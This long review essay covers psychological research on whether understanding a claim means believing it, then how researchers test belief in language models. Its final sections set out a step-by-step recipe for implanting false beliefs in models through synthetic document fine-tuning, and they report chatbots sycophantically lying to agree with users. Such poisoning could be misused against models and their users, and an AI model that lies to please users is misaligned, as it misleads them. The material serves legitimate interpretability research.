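They are just as critical of Descartes. They argue that to understand "Mountains are high", a reader builds a model of the situation, perhaps a line of peaks on the horizon, which requires drawing on what she knows and checking whether the sentence fits. If so, she starts checking the sentence before she has finished working out what it describes. A reader who knows Paris well might then never accept the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome or be neutral about it. Spinoza allowed something close to this in the case of the winged horse.

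### Staying undecided

People can't use prior knowledge to judge a claim about a stranger, so such claims are a better test of whether people can stay neutral. Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, argues that entertaining a claim is an attitude that can't be reduced to others and is best understood through what it is like to do it. But Mandelbaum denies that people can observe their own beliefs, so the feeling of being neutral won't persuade him. Answering this objection requires an indirect measure.

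In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) tested whether people accept whatever they understand. As Peters describes the experiment, participants saw a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best". The experimenters marked some statements as true and others as false, and left the rest unmarked. A word then appeared for a quarter of a second, and participants had to decide quickly whether it was an English word. If people accept whatever they understand, they should recognise "optimist" as quickly after an unmarked statement as after one marked true. But participants recognised such words faster after statements marked true than after statements that were unmarked or marked false.

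Gilbert's vocabulary experiment lacked this comparison. The result favours the understanding-first view but isn't decisive, because participants may have believed the unmarked statements weakly and the ones marked true more strongly. A defender of Gilbert's view who says this still has to find an effect of weak belief that understanding alone wouldn't produce.

Hasson and colleagues also studied why distraction makes people mistake falsehoods for truths. They suspected that it depends on whether a person learns anything from hearing that a statement is false. If people hear that a man does not own a television, they can picture an unusual sort of life, but hearing that he does not drink tea for breakfast gives them hardly anything to picture. Participants studied faces paired with statements of both kinds, labelled true or false, and on some trials they also had to judge the pitch of a tone.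 According to Mandelbaum, judging the tone made people more likely to report false statements as true only when the falsehood was uninformative. When it was informative, distraction affected true and false statements equally.

Mandelbaum objects that the explanation is incoherent, because a person would have to know whether a claim would be informative if false before she had considered it. But the result could also arise if she were neutral about both statements at first and the difference lay only in what she managed to store afterwards. "Has no television" is easy to store as a fact about the man. She may have to store the original statement about the tea with a separate note that it is false, and she can easily forget the note.

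His other reply is more plausible. A person without a television is surprising, so participants probably thought about him for longer and remembered him better. In that case, the result Hasson and colleagues found would not be evidence about belief. But differences in memory could then explain Gilbert's result too, because learning that a twyrin is not a doctor leaves a person with no idea what a twyrin is, which makes it as forgettable as the tea.

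People may also look credulous because experimenters don't let them answer that they don't know. In *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) found that participants who had to choose between "true" and "false" tended to choose "true", as in earlier studies. When participants could indicate that they were undecided, the bias disappeared.

This is a serious problem for studies that force a choice, but participants in Gilbert's vocabulary test could answer "no information", and distraction still led them to call more of the false statements true. Mandelbaum can also reply that choosing "unsure" is a conscious judgment, which may differ from what a person believes. That reply is weak by itself, because it could be used to dismiss almost any answer a participant gave. A better reply is that some people who choose "unsure" may lean towards "true" without wanting to commit themselves.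 An experimenter could check this by asking undecided participants to place a small bet.

Peters has a more general doubt about studies that put people under pressure. Gilbert assumes that overloading or interrupting people reveals what the early stages of their thinking had already produced. But the pressure itself might cause the acceptance. Peters suggests that people might stay neutral about a claim while they have attention to spare and accept it when they run short.

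Peters applies this to the participants who rated themselves by scores they knew to be bogus. Levy and Mandelbaum say the participants did so because they lacked the mental energy to reject the scores in a fast-paced experiment. Peters points out that, if so, the experiment shows nothing about people who do have the energy. His alternative needs a reason why an overloaded mind would settle on "true" instead of giving up, and a fairly obvious one is that most of what people hear is true.

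### A workspace for suppositions

If people can hold a claim in mind without accepting it, the mind needs some way to keep it apart from what they believe. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich (2000) propose a separate workspace for this, the Possible World Box. Claims in the box can have the same content as beliefs and are in the same mental code, and the same mechanisms draw inferences from both and update both. The claims differ from beliefs in where they are held and what they do.

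Nichols and Stich illustrate the problem with a pretend tea party that the psychologist Alan Leslie held for two-year-olds. A child pretends to fill two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back, then asks which cup is empty. Both have been empty all along, but the children point to the one that was turned over. On their theory, the box contains the claim that both cups are full. When the child sees the experimenter upend one, she uses what she knows about upended cups to infer that this one is now empty, and that conclusion goes into the box too. She can still believe that there was never any tea.

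Nichols and Stich also explain why pretending leads to action. A child who talks into a banana actually wants to behave in a way that fits the scene she is imagining, and she needs no false belief about the banana. The same workspace could handle the embedded claims. A reader of "if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could put the claim there, infer that the tower is in Italy, and add only the whole "if" sentence to her beliefs.

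Suppositions can still have real effects. In a conversation that Nichols and Stich reproduce, a girl suggests pretending that a monster is coming, and four-year-old Abe refuses because it's too scary. He doesn't have to believe in the monster for the idea to frighten him. A frightening supposition could likewise be enough to explain the slight sweating that Mandelbaum expects near dogs.

Some people think pretence doesn't require a special workspace. A child might just believe that if the cups had been full, one of them would now be empty, and want to act accordingly. But to have that belief, she still has to represent the cups as full without accepting that they are.

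Acceptance-first theorists can also keep claims apart. Bongiorno explains that, on their view, a person's beliefs lie in separate fragments, which can contradict one another and guide behaviour in different situations. If one fragment contained the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the belief lasted only as long as an "if" sentence and never affected the person's travel plans, it would be very hard to distinguish from a supposition in a workspace. The two theories differ over what happens when nothing intervenes. A belief should keep influencing what the person does until she stops it, whereas a supposition should stay in the workspace until something leads her to accept it.

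A brain-imaging study, *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues, 2023), bears on whether people have to stop themselves from believing what they think about. Seventy people played a shell game with hidden objects, in which the experimenters led them to believe, to want or merely to think that, for example, a dog was in the upper right corner. The right inferior frontal gyrus, a region towards the front of the brain, was more active when participants thought this without believing it, whether or not they wanted it to be true. Bernhard and colleagues interpret the extra activity as "unbelieving", a process that inhibits a belief that would otherwise form by default.

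This supports the acceptance-first view without relying on distraction or on memory for labels. But a follower of Descartes can explain it too. Someone who imagines the dog in one corner may need inhibition to keep that thought from affecting what she says about where the dog is, even if she never believed it. The scanner tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds, so it can't detect a belief that lasted a fraction of a second before the inhibition began. Bernhard and colleagues describe their findings only as consistent with a version of the Spinozan theory.

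Delusions are a harder case for anyone who wants to separate suppositions from beliefs. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Yet many never look for the missing person, and some stay on friendly terms with the "impostor". Some philosophers conclude that these patients only imagine the replacement and mistake their imagining for a belief. Bongiorno points out that the acceptance-first theory, if true, rules this out, because a patient who imagines the replacement entertains it and therefore believes it. The fragments would explain why the belief affects so little of what the patient does.

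Bongiorno assumes the theory to see what follows from it. He notes that others dispute the evidence, including Nadarevic and Erdfelder, who got very different results from experiments similar to Gilbert's. His argument also applies to a psychiatrist who writes down that a patient's wife is an impostor. She has entertained the claim too, so on this theory she believes it, at least for a moment. Unlike the patient, she then rejects it. Bongiorno suggests that delusions capture the attention patients would need to reject them, and cites studies in which people with persecutory delusions were unusually slow to name the ink colour of threatening words. A follower of Descartes could use the same findings to explain why a patient fails to keep a frightening supposition separate from his beliefs.

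## The view that false claims are accepted when memory loses their source

Spinoza and Descartes disagreed about what happens when a person takes in a claim. A third explanation of false beliefs is that people later forget where a claim came from. A person may correctly reject a false claim when she reads it but believe it weeks later, because she remembers the claim but not where she read it or why she rejected it.

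*How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005) uses the claim that shark cartilage helps arthritis as an example. Suppose a woman with arthritis sees the claim in a tabloid headline and dismisses it because she doesn't trust the tabloid. A month later, she notices a bottle of shark cartilage in a pharmacy. She remembers the claim but not where she saw it. She wonders whether her doctor mentioned it, and she buys the bottle.

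### Working out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account of such mistakes. On this account, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, since it has no fixed label that gives the source. They use how much they can see and hear in it, when and where it seems to have happened, what they felt, and how much thinking went into it. According to the online thesaurus Loterre, the basic rule is that people take a memory for a real event if it is rich in sights, places and feelings, and for something they imagined if it mostly contains traces of their own mental effort.

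The rule usually works, but it sometimes fails. People can mistake a vivid daydream for a real event or a dull event for a thought, which is why they sometimes can't tell whether they took their pills or only meant to. Johnson and colleagues apply the framework to eyewitness testimony and to the way people come to take fiction as fact, as when a reader believes something about the Vatican that a novelist made up.

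People can lose track even of their own contributions. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think up solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, the participants were asked where each idea came from. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than if the participant had done both. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

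When a memory holds too little detail to identify a source, people rely on cruder cues, above all whether the claim feels familiar. Familiarity comes quickly and without effort, while recollecting the details takes effort and often fails. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, explain why this leads to more mistakes about false claims than about true ones. If a person has learned that a claim is true, familiarity and recollection both lead her to the right answer, so she can lose one and still be right. If she has learned that it is false, only recollection leads her to the right answer, and it fades faster than familiarity. So the woman in the pharmacy can go from a correct judgment to a false belief without learning anything new about cartilage.

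### Repetition, distrusted sources and retractions

If people treat familiarity as evidence, repeating a claim should make them believe it more, even when they have no new reason to. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino tested this in 1977 by asking students to rate the truth of plausible but obscure statements on a seven-point scale, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the other statements stayed level. This illusory truth effect has held up very well. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010 and found a moderate effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

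Knowledge protects some people from the effect of repetition. In two experiments by Brashier (2018), older adults, but not young adults, showed the effect only for claims they lacked knowledge about. It is unclear whether repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones or just readier to answer "true", a question Heck and Schmidt raise in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*.

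The students in 1977 had no reason to distrust the statements, so they could not have forgotten rejecting them. The sleeper effect is closer to the pharmacy case. In 1951, Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students were told that an article came from a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately after reading, a net 23% of students who trusted the source had moved towards the article's view, compared with 7% of those who distrusted it. Four weeks later, the figures were about 12% and 14%, so trusted sources were no more persuasive than distrusted ones. Students had learned as many facts from one kind of source as from the other.

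Kelman and Hovland later found that reminding people of the speaker restored the difference. This strongly supports the memory account, because the reminder gave people no new information about the topic. But other researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect, and by the 1970s some were ready to abandon it. In their 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found support for a narrower version, in which persuasion grows over time if both the arguments and the reason for distrust made a strong impression at first. It grows more if people learn of that reason after reading the message. This last finding also fits Gilbert's view, since those readers had time to accept the message before they had any reason to reject it.

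Similarly, people can keep relying on a claim after it has been retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked afterwards about the smoke or the explosions, participants still mentioned the paint. Swire and colleagues report that a simple retraction typically only halves the number of such references. Walter and Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections don't fully remove the influence of misinformation, though the remaining influence was small on average (a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.05).

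Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, describe how memory could produce the continued influence effect: a question about smoke automatically brings the paint to mind, and the person fails to recollect the correction. Consistent with this, Lewandowsky reports on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World that people relied much less on misinformation when the effect had been explained to them in advance. He suggests that the explanation helped them mark the information as false and look for that mark later.

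Yet many participants in the warehouse experiments used the paint in their answers even though they could recall the retraction when asked, so forgetting can't fully explain the effect. Another plausible reason is that the retraction leaves the fire without a cause, and people prefer a discredited explanation to none. In any case, the effect provides little evidence for or against Gilbert's theory, because the first report presented the paint as a fact and participants had good reason to accept it.

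### Warnings remembered as endorsements

Skurnik and colleagues looked for a case in which the memory account and Gilbert's theory predict opposite results. They showed 32 students and 32 people aged 71 to 86 health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants saw half the claims once and half three times, always with the label, and took a test either 30 minutes or three days later. For each claim on the test, they answered "true", "false" or "new". The table gives the share of false claims that they called true.

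| Participants and delay | One warning | Three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, three days | 24% | 14% |

Extra warnings helped the older adults after half an hour, but after three days the same warnings made them more likely to call false claims true. They did not become equally prone to calling true claims false (16% after one presentation, 19% after three), so general confusion does not explain the result.

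Gilbert's theory does not easily explain this reversal. If a person believes a claim until she attaches a "false" tag to it, three warnings give her three chances to attach the tag, and the results after 30 minutes suggest that the warnings worked. Even if tags are lost over time, people should still reject claims with three warnings at least as often as claims with one. On the memory account, each warning strengthened both the recollection that the claim was false and the claim's familiarity, and three days later the older adults had lost much of the recollection but kept the familiarity.

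A second experiment produced a similar pattern without the long delay. Some participants saw claims twice with question marks in place of a label and learned that the claims were false only on the third showing. Twenty minutes later, older adults called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of false claims they had seen just once.

The theory has held up better than the practical advice people drew from it. Many writers took the result to mean that correcting a myth can make people believe it more than if it had never been corrected. Skurnik and colleagues couldn't show this because every group received corrections. Swire and colleagues add that all the claims were actually true, which may have made some participants distrust the labels. The numbers were also small. If half the older adults took the delayed test, the rise from 28% to 40% amounts to about 17 extra mistakes in 144 answers.

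Later experiments have mostly found no backfire effect. Ecker and colleagues tested obscure claims, for instance about Scotland's national animal, on 1,718 people in three experiments. After a week, people who had seen a false claim only in a correction held no stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen it. Ecker and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several retractions worked better than one. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports that a list of myths marked as false did not increase misconceptions immediately or seven days later.

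Swire and colleagues found a milder version of the forgetting that the memory account predicts. Their participants rated statements, learned which were true, and rated them again after delays of up to three weeks. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect*, belief in the myths stayed below its starting level throughout, but the corrections became less effective over time. Confirming a fact had a more lasting effect than retracting a myth over one week, particularly among older adults, but this difference was gone over three weeks. Corrections lasted longer when they explained why a myth was false than when they just called it false. A rejected claim can therefore regain some credibility, but it does not usually become more credible than it was before the correction.

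### Telling memory apart from guessing

Someone who calls a false statement true may remember it that way, or may just be guessing after forgetting the label. In *Spinoza's error*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) separated the two with a multinomial model, which breaks each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each step from the full pattern of answers. The model has these quantities:

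- *D* is the probability that she recognises the statement from the study session.
- *d* is the probability that she remembers the label of a statement she recognises.
- *a* is the probability that she guesses "true" if she recognises the statement but has forgotten its label.
- *b* is the probability that she guesses she has seen a statement she doesn't recognise, and *g* is the probability that she then guesses it was true.

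She can answer "true" to a false statement in two ways, so the total probability of that answer is *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder's participants studied trivia statements from three sources, one that made only true statements, one that made only false ones, and one that made equal numbers of both. Some participants knew in advance which source was which. If people tag only falsehoods, as Gilbert's theory holds, they should remember which statements were false better than which were true. The participants who knew about the sources remembered both equally well, after 20 minutes and after a week.

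A simplified example shows how errors can be lopsided even when people remember both labels equally well. Suppose people recognise 80% of statements and call the rest "new". They remember the label for half of the statements they recognise, and guess "true" 70% of the time when they have forgotten it. They then call 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28% of the false statements true and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12% of the true statements false. Now suppose a distraction lowers label memory from 50% to 20% and changes nothing else.

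| | Label memory 0.5 | Label memory 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False statements called true | 28% | 45% |
| True statements called false | 12% | 19% |
| False statements called false | 52% | 35% |
| True statements called true | 68% | 61% |

The distraction lowers accuracy by 17 points on false statements but only 7 on true ones. People forget both labels equally often, but when they forget and guess "true," they are right about the true statements. The calculation doesn't require anyone to accept a statement while reading it.

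This doesn't yet reproduce Gilbert's result, in which distraction barely reduced accuracy on true statements. If the bias toward guessing "true" is fixed, distraction leaves that accuracy unchanged only when people who have forgotten a label *always* guess "true". They would then never call a true statement false, but Gilbert's participants did so about a fifth of the time. The guessing model therefore fits his result only if the bias grows under distraction. In the example, raising it from 0.7 to about 0.81 would keep accuracy on true statements at 68%.

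A growing bias toward guessing "true" can account for Gilbert's figures. If the tone reduced label memory equally for both kinds of statement, from about a third of them to about a fifth, and shifted the guesses from an even split to a little over two to one in favour of "true", the percentages of "true" and "false" answers would be within two points of his. But his figures fit about as well if the tone destroyed only the memory of "false" labels, as he believed. His experiment produced too few answers to distinguish between the two explanations.

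Other experiments can distinguish the guessing explanation from the view that people store no memory of a statement being true. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) cites later studies in which distraction weakened this memory, which is hard to explain if people don't store it. Distracted people also guessed "true" more often, as the guessing explanation requires.

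Nadarevic and Bell's experiment is the most careful test of the tagging idea so far. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and showed 208 people 60 advertising claims for invented brands. Green badges marked true claims, red badges marked false ones, and 12 unchecked claims had no badge. One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones.

People in the first group remembered the label of about 62% of the true claims they recognised and 66% of the false ones. In the second group, the figures were 61% and 57%. Neither difference was statistically reliable. A version of the model in which people store tags only for false claims fitted the data very badly.

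Guessing, however, differed greatly between the groups. People who had seen mostly true claims guessed "true" about 70% of the time, and people who had seen mostly false claims did so about 27% of the time. The model's estimates for recognised claims imply that people in the mostly true group would recognise but call true about 8% of the false claims, and recognise but call false about 4% of the true ones. In the mostly false group, the figures are about 4% and 12%. The apparent bias towards belief becomes a bias towards disbelief, although memory for the labels is much the same.

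Nadarevic and Bell report an exception in one earlier experiment with Gilbert's invented Hopi words, where people remembered "true" labels better than "false" ones. They suggest that people store whichever label is informative, and that only "true" is informative for invented words.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the mind saves effort by tagging only false claims. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people accept claims as they read them. A person might accept an advertising claim as she reads it, then see the green badge and store in memory that someone had confirmed the claim. She would then remember the badge just as well as if she had kept an open mind.

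### Errors that come too soon

Forgetting takes time, so it can't explain the effects in this dispute that appear almost immediately. For example, the quick response to "clumsy" after "Surgeons aren't butchers" comes too soon for forgetting to have caused it, whether or not the response involves acceptance.

The memory account can explain some fast errors if the person never stored the label, as may have happened with Gilbert's tone. This explanation is less convincing for Pantazi and colleagues' mock trials, where statements in the unreliable voice swayed even attentive listeners. Those listeners may still have mixed up the voices by the time they judged the criminals. An experimenter could test this by asking them which voice had spoken each statement. If a listener correctly attributes a statement to the unreliable voice and it still affects the sentence she gives, source confusion does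 not explain that effect.

The account also has to explain why people who forget a label lean towards "true". Skurnik and colleagues answer that most of what people hear is true, so a familiar claim is usually true. They mention another experiment in which the illusion reversed when participants thought that the earlier claims were probably false. Nadarevic and Bell's guessing figures fit the same explanation. Mandelbaum could reply that remembering a claim means thinking it again, which on his theory means accepting it again. He would then need to explain why people who expect falsehoods mostly guess "false", perhaps by treating those guesses as conscious judgments that hide a weaker belief.

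The memory account doesn't settle whether readers believe a false claim while reading it. The woman with arthritis may have believed the headline for half a second before dismissing it, or she may never have believed it. In either case, she would buy the bottle a month later, once she had forgotten that she read the claim in a tabloid.

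## How to measure whether a language model accepts a claim

The three views extend fairly naturally to language models, though nobody devised them with models in mind. If a text states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and carries a disclaimer that this is false, the views predict roughly the following.

| View | A model reads the text in its prompt | A model trains on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-first | It treats the claim as true at first and rejects it only with further processing | It accepts the claim by default, despite the disclaimer |
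| Understanding-first | It can use the claim without ever treating it as true | It can learn that such texts contain the claim without accepting it |
| Memory | It rejects the claim as long as the disclaimer is in view | It keeps the claim, loses the disclaimer and later accepts the claim |

The acceptance-first view and the memory account both predict a false belief after training, so finding one doesn't show which is right. If the memory account is right, reminding the model of the disclaimer should restore its rejection of the claim, as a reminder of the speaker did for Kelman and Hovland's participants. The understanding-first view makes the weakest prediction, because it allows the model to accept the claim later.

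### Why asking the model is not enough

A model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may have accepted that claim, or it may be repeating a sentence, complying with the user or playing a part. Repetition can depend on how the prompt is worded, and the GPT-J model that Meng and colleagues edited placed the tower in Rome only for certain wordings. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that chatbots often comply by agreeing with a user's beliefs instead of telling the truth, probably because the people who rated their answers during training preferred agreement.

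Models also play roles well. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to speak as historical figures. The model stayed in character every time they asked about its name, birthplace or era. A model playing Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing anything about DNA, though it can explain DNA a moment later.

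In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama a description of a false world and told it to pretend that the description was true. The model gave the false answers to open and multiple-choice questions, but much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. From those questions alone, the pretence would have looked like acceptance.

### Four criteria

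An experimenter can measure how confident a person is in a claim by offering her bets on it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) point out that this doesn't work with a language model, because it can't collect winnings. But researchers can read every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning one that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four criteria for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and no single criterion is enough.

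Accuracy means that claims are correctly marked as true or false on subjects the model should know about. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone in 2023, when they trained classifiers on models' activations to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added some, and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The classifiers had learned some other property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

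A measure of belief is coherent if it gives a claim and its denial opposite labels and gives paraphrases the same label. Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true, and Burns and colleagues used coherence in 2022 to look for beliefs without any labelled examples. Their method broke down on negated sentences. Coherence also isn't enough to identify belief, because many other properties are coherent too. For example, in a consistent novel where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a claim and its denial are never both true, so "true in the novel" would pass the test.

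A representation is uniform if it works the same way for every subject, including cities, numbers and plants. A representation of whether a sentence is grammatical would be uniform, but it has nothing to do with belief. The criterion of use requires the model to use the representation in producing text. A model speaking as Darwin presumably uses a representation of what Darwin would say, but it needn't accept those claims.

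Herrmann and Levinstein treat the accuracy requirement as a starting point for testing whether a model accepts a falsehood. Researchers first identify the representation using claims that the model should get right, and can then apply it to claims that the model may have wrong.

### Truth probes

The usual tool for finding such a representation is a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations for a statement and gives a probability that the statement is true:

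p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activation values at one layer, usually at the last token of the statement, and *w* is the list of the probe's coefficients, one for each value. The product *w·h* is the sum of each value times its coefficient, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a model had two activation values, *h* = (3, 1), and the probe had *w* = (1, −0.5) and *b* = −0.5, then *w·h* + *b* would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88.

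Researchers fit *w* and *b* to statements they know to be true or false, without changing the model. *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activation lies along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that this one, logistic regression, was among the most accurate, with the best results in the middle layers.

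After early attempts by Burns and by Azaria and Mitchell, Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction could separate true from false statements and often carried over from one set of statements to another, but negation remained a problem. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues addressed this by fitting two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when the sentence is negative. *Social Priors* (2026) used the general direction on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and it perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated statements. Some of the earlier trouble with negation may have come from the choice of layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain facts classify negated facts almost exactly backwards in early layers but classify them well in the middle ones.

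Even a probe that handles negation may track what people are likely to say instead of what the model treats as true. *Are language models rational?* argues that pretraining shapes a model's internal states only to help it predict text, and a state can do that well while representing something false. Later training can reward truthful answers, which might make truth the standard for some of these states.

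The evidence on this objection is mixed. "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" is true, but hardly anyone writes it, so a probe that marks such sentences as true isn't just measuring how common they are. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also found that a classifier given only the words of a statement does little better than chance on most of the standard sets of true and false statements. But the same paper reports that when researchers trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one is smaller, it classified only 7% correctly in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion. The first probe was wrong so often that it had probably learned something like whether the larger number came first.

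A more direct check is to train a probe on a dataset that *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes as labeling text only by its likelihood under the model. If the probe can sort true statements from false ones, likelihood may explain much of what truth probes detect.

The objection matters most for claims that a researcher has added to the training data. If a model is trained on thousands of documents that place the tower in Rome, a probe that tracks likelihood would give a higher reading for "The tower is in Rome" whether or not the model accepts the claim. Probes also don't reliably detect when a model is merely complying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on different kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B each worked on the statements used to train the others, but failed to detect lies the model told in order to agree with a user.

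### Implanting a false claim

To study acceptance, researchers need a false claim that the model did not accept beforehand. They can create one with synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in April 2025. Slocum and colleagues used this version:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
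2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then think up particular documents, write them in full and revise them.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each document, but don't train the model to predict the marker.
4. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model on everything, as in pretraining.

The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for roughly $80.

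Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others described earlier events that could have happened but didn't, or contained subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

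They compared fine-tuning with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive texts to place before the conversation and kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they broke each description into single-sentence edits and used AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same general kind as Meng and colleagues' edit.

The tests covered generality, robustness and internal representation. One implanted claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on baking temperature but didn't mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or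 the truth.

To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To test how the model represented the claims internally, they trained truth probes on general knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe classed it as true and the fact it replaced as false.

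| Method | Generality | Robustness | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Mostly passed |
| Direct weight editing | Failed | Failed | Mostly failed |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Mostly passed | Mostly passed | Mostly passed |

Most of the exceptions involve blatantly false claims. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The more plausible claims held up in nearly every test. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, but the extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model noted that baking at 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

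Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on many kinds of document, but they applied the claim less in indirect tasks. A researcher who asked only direct questions would have missed this difference. Models trained on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so they had learned more than a set of English phrases.

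### Claims that look true but collapse

When claims were given in the prompt, the standard probe classed most of them as true and the facts they contradicted as false. The model also used the claims in its work, but it often abandoned them when someone challenged it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" the claims are false.

The results don't quite establish that. The probe may track what is true according to the text in front of the model, in which case the model never accepted the claim. But the model may also have accepted it provisionally and given it up after an objection, as Gilbert's view allows. People also abandon beliefs they really hold when they hear a good argument.

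A fairer test would compare these retreats with how often the model backs down from things it surely accepts. Sturgeon and colleagues collected some of the data for this by having models state a claim and then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama models fine-tuned to play historical figures stood by 65% of statements that were true in the figure's day and are still true, but only 14% of falsehoods that the figure would have believed. The gap suggests that the models didn't accept the falsehoods, but they also gave up about a third of the truths. Another Llama model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, stood by ordinary truths 35% of the time and false claims 56% of the time.

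In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, the probe scores mostly agreed with how the models responded to challenges. The average false statement scores 0 on the probes and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama to play a historical figure raised the score of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Within the role-playing models, the chance that a model would defend a statement rose from about 7% to 27% as the statement's probe score went from one standard deviation below average to one above. This correlation is weak (0.21), so neither measure can replace the other.

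Prompting changed the probe readings much more in Slocum and colleagues' experiments than in Sturgeon and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for a particular claim, while Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing prompts described a character and left the model to infer the character's beliefs. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that readings can also change within a conversation, so the result can depend on when a researcher takes them.

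### Stricter probes

An ordinary truth probe could miss a difference between implanted claims and real knowledge, because nobody trained it to find one. Slocum and colleagues therefore built an adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject.

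The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For those claims, the researchers found no single direction that revealed the falsehood.

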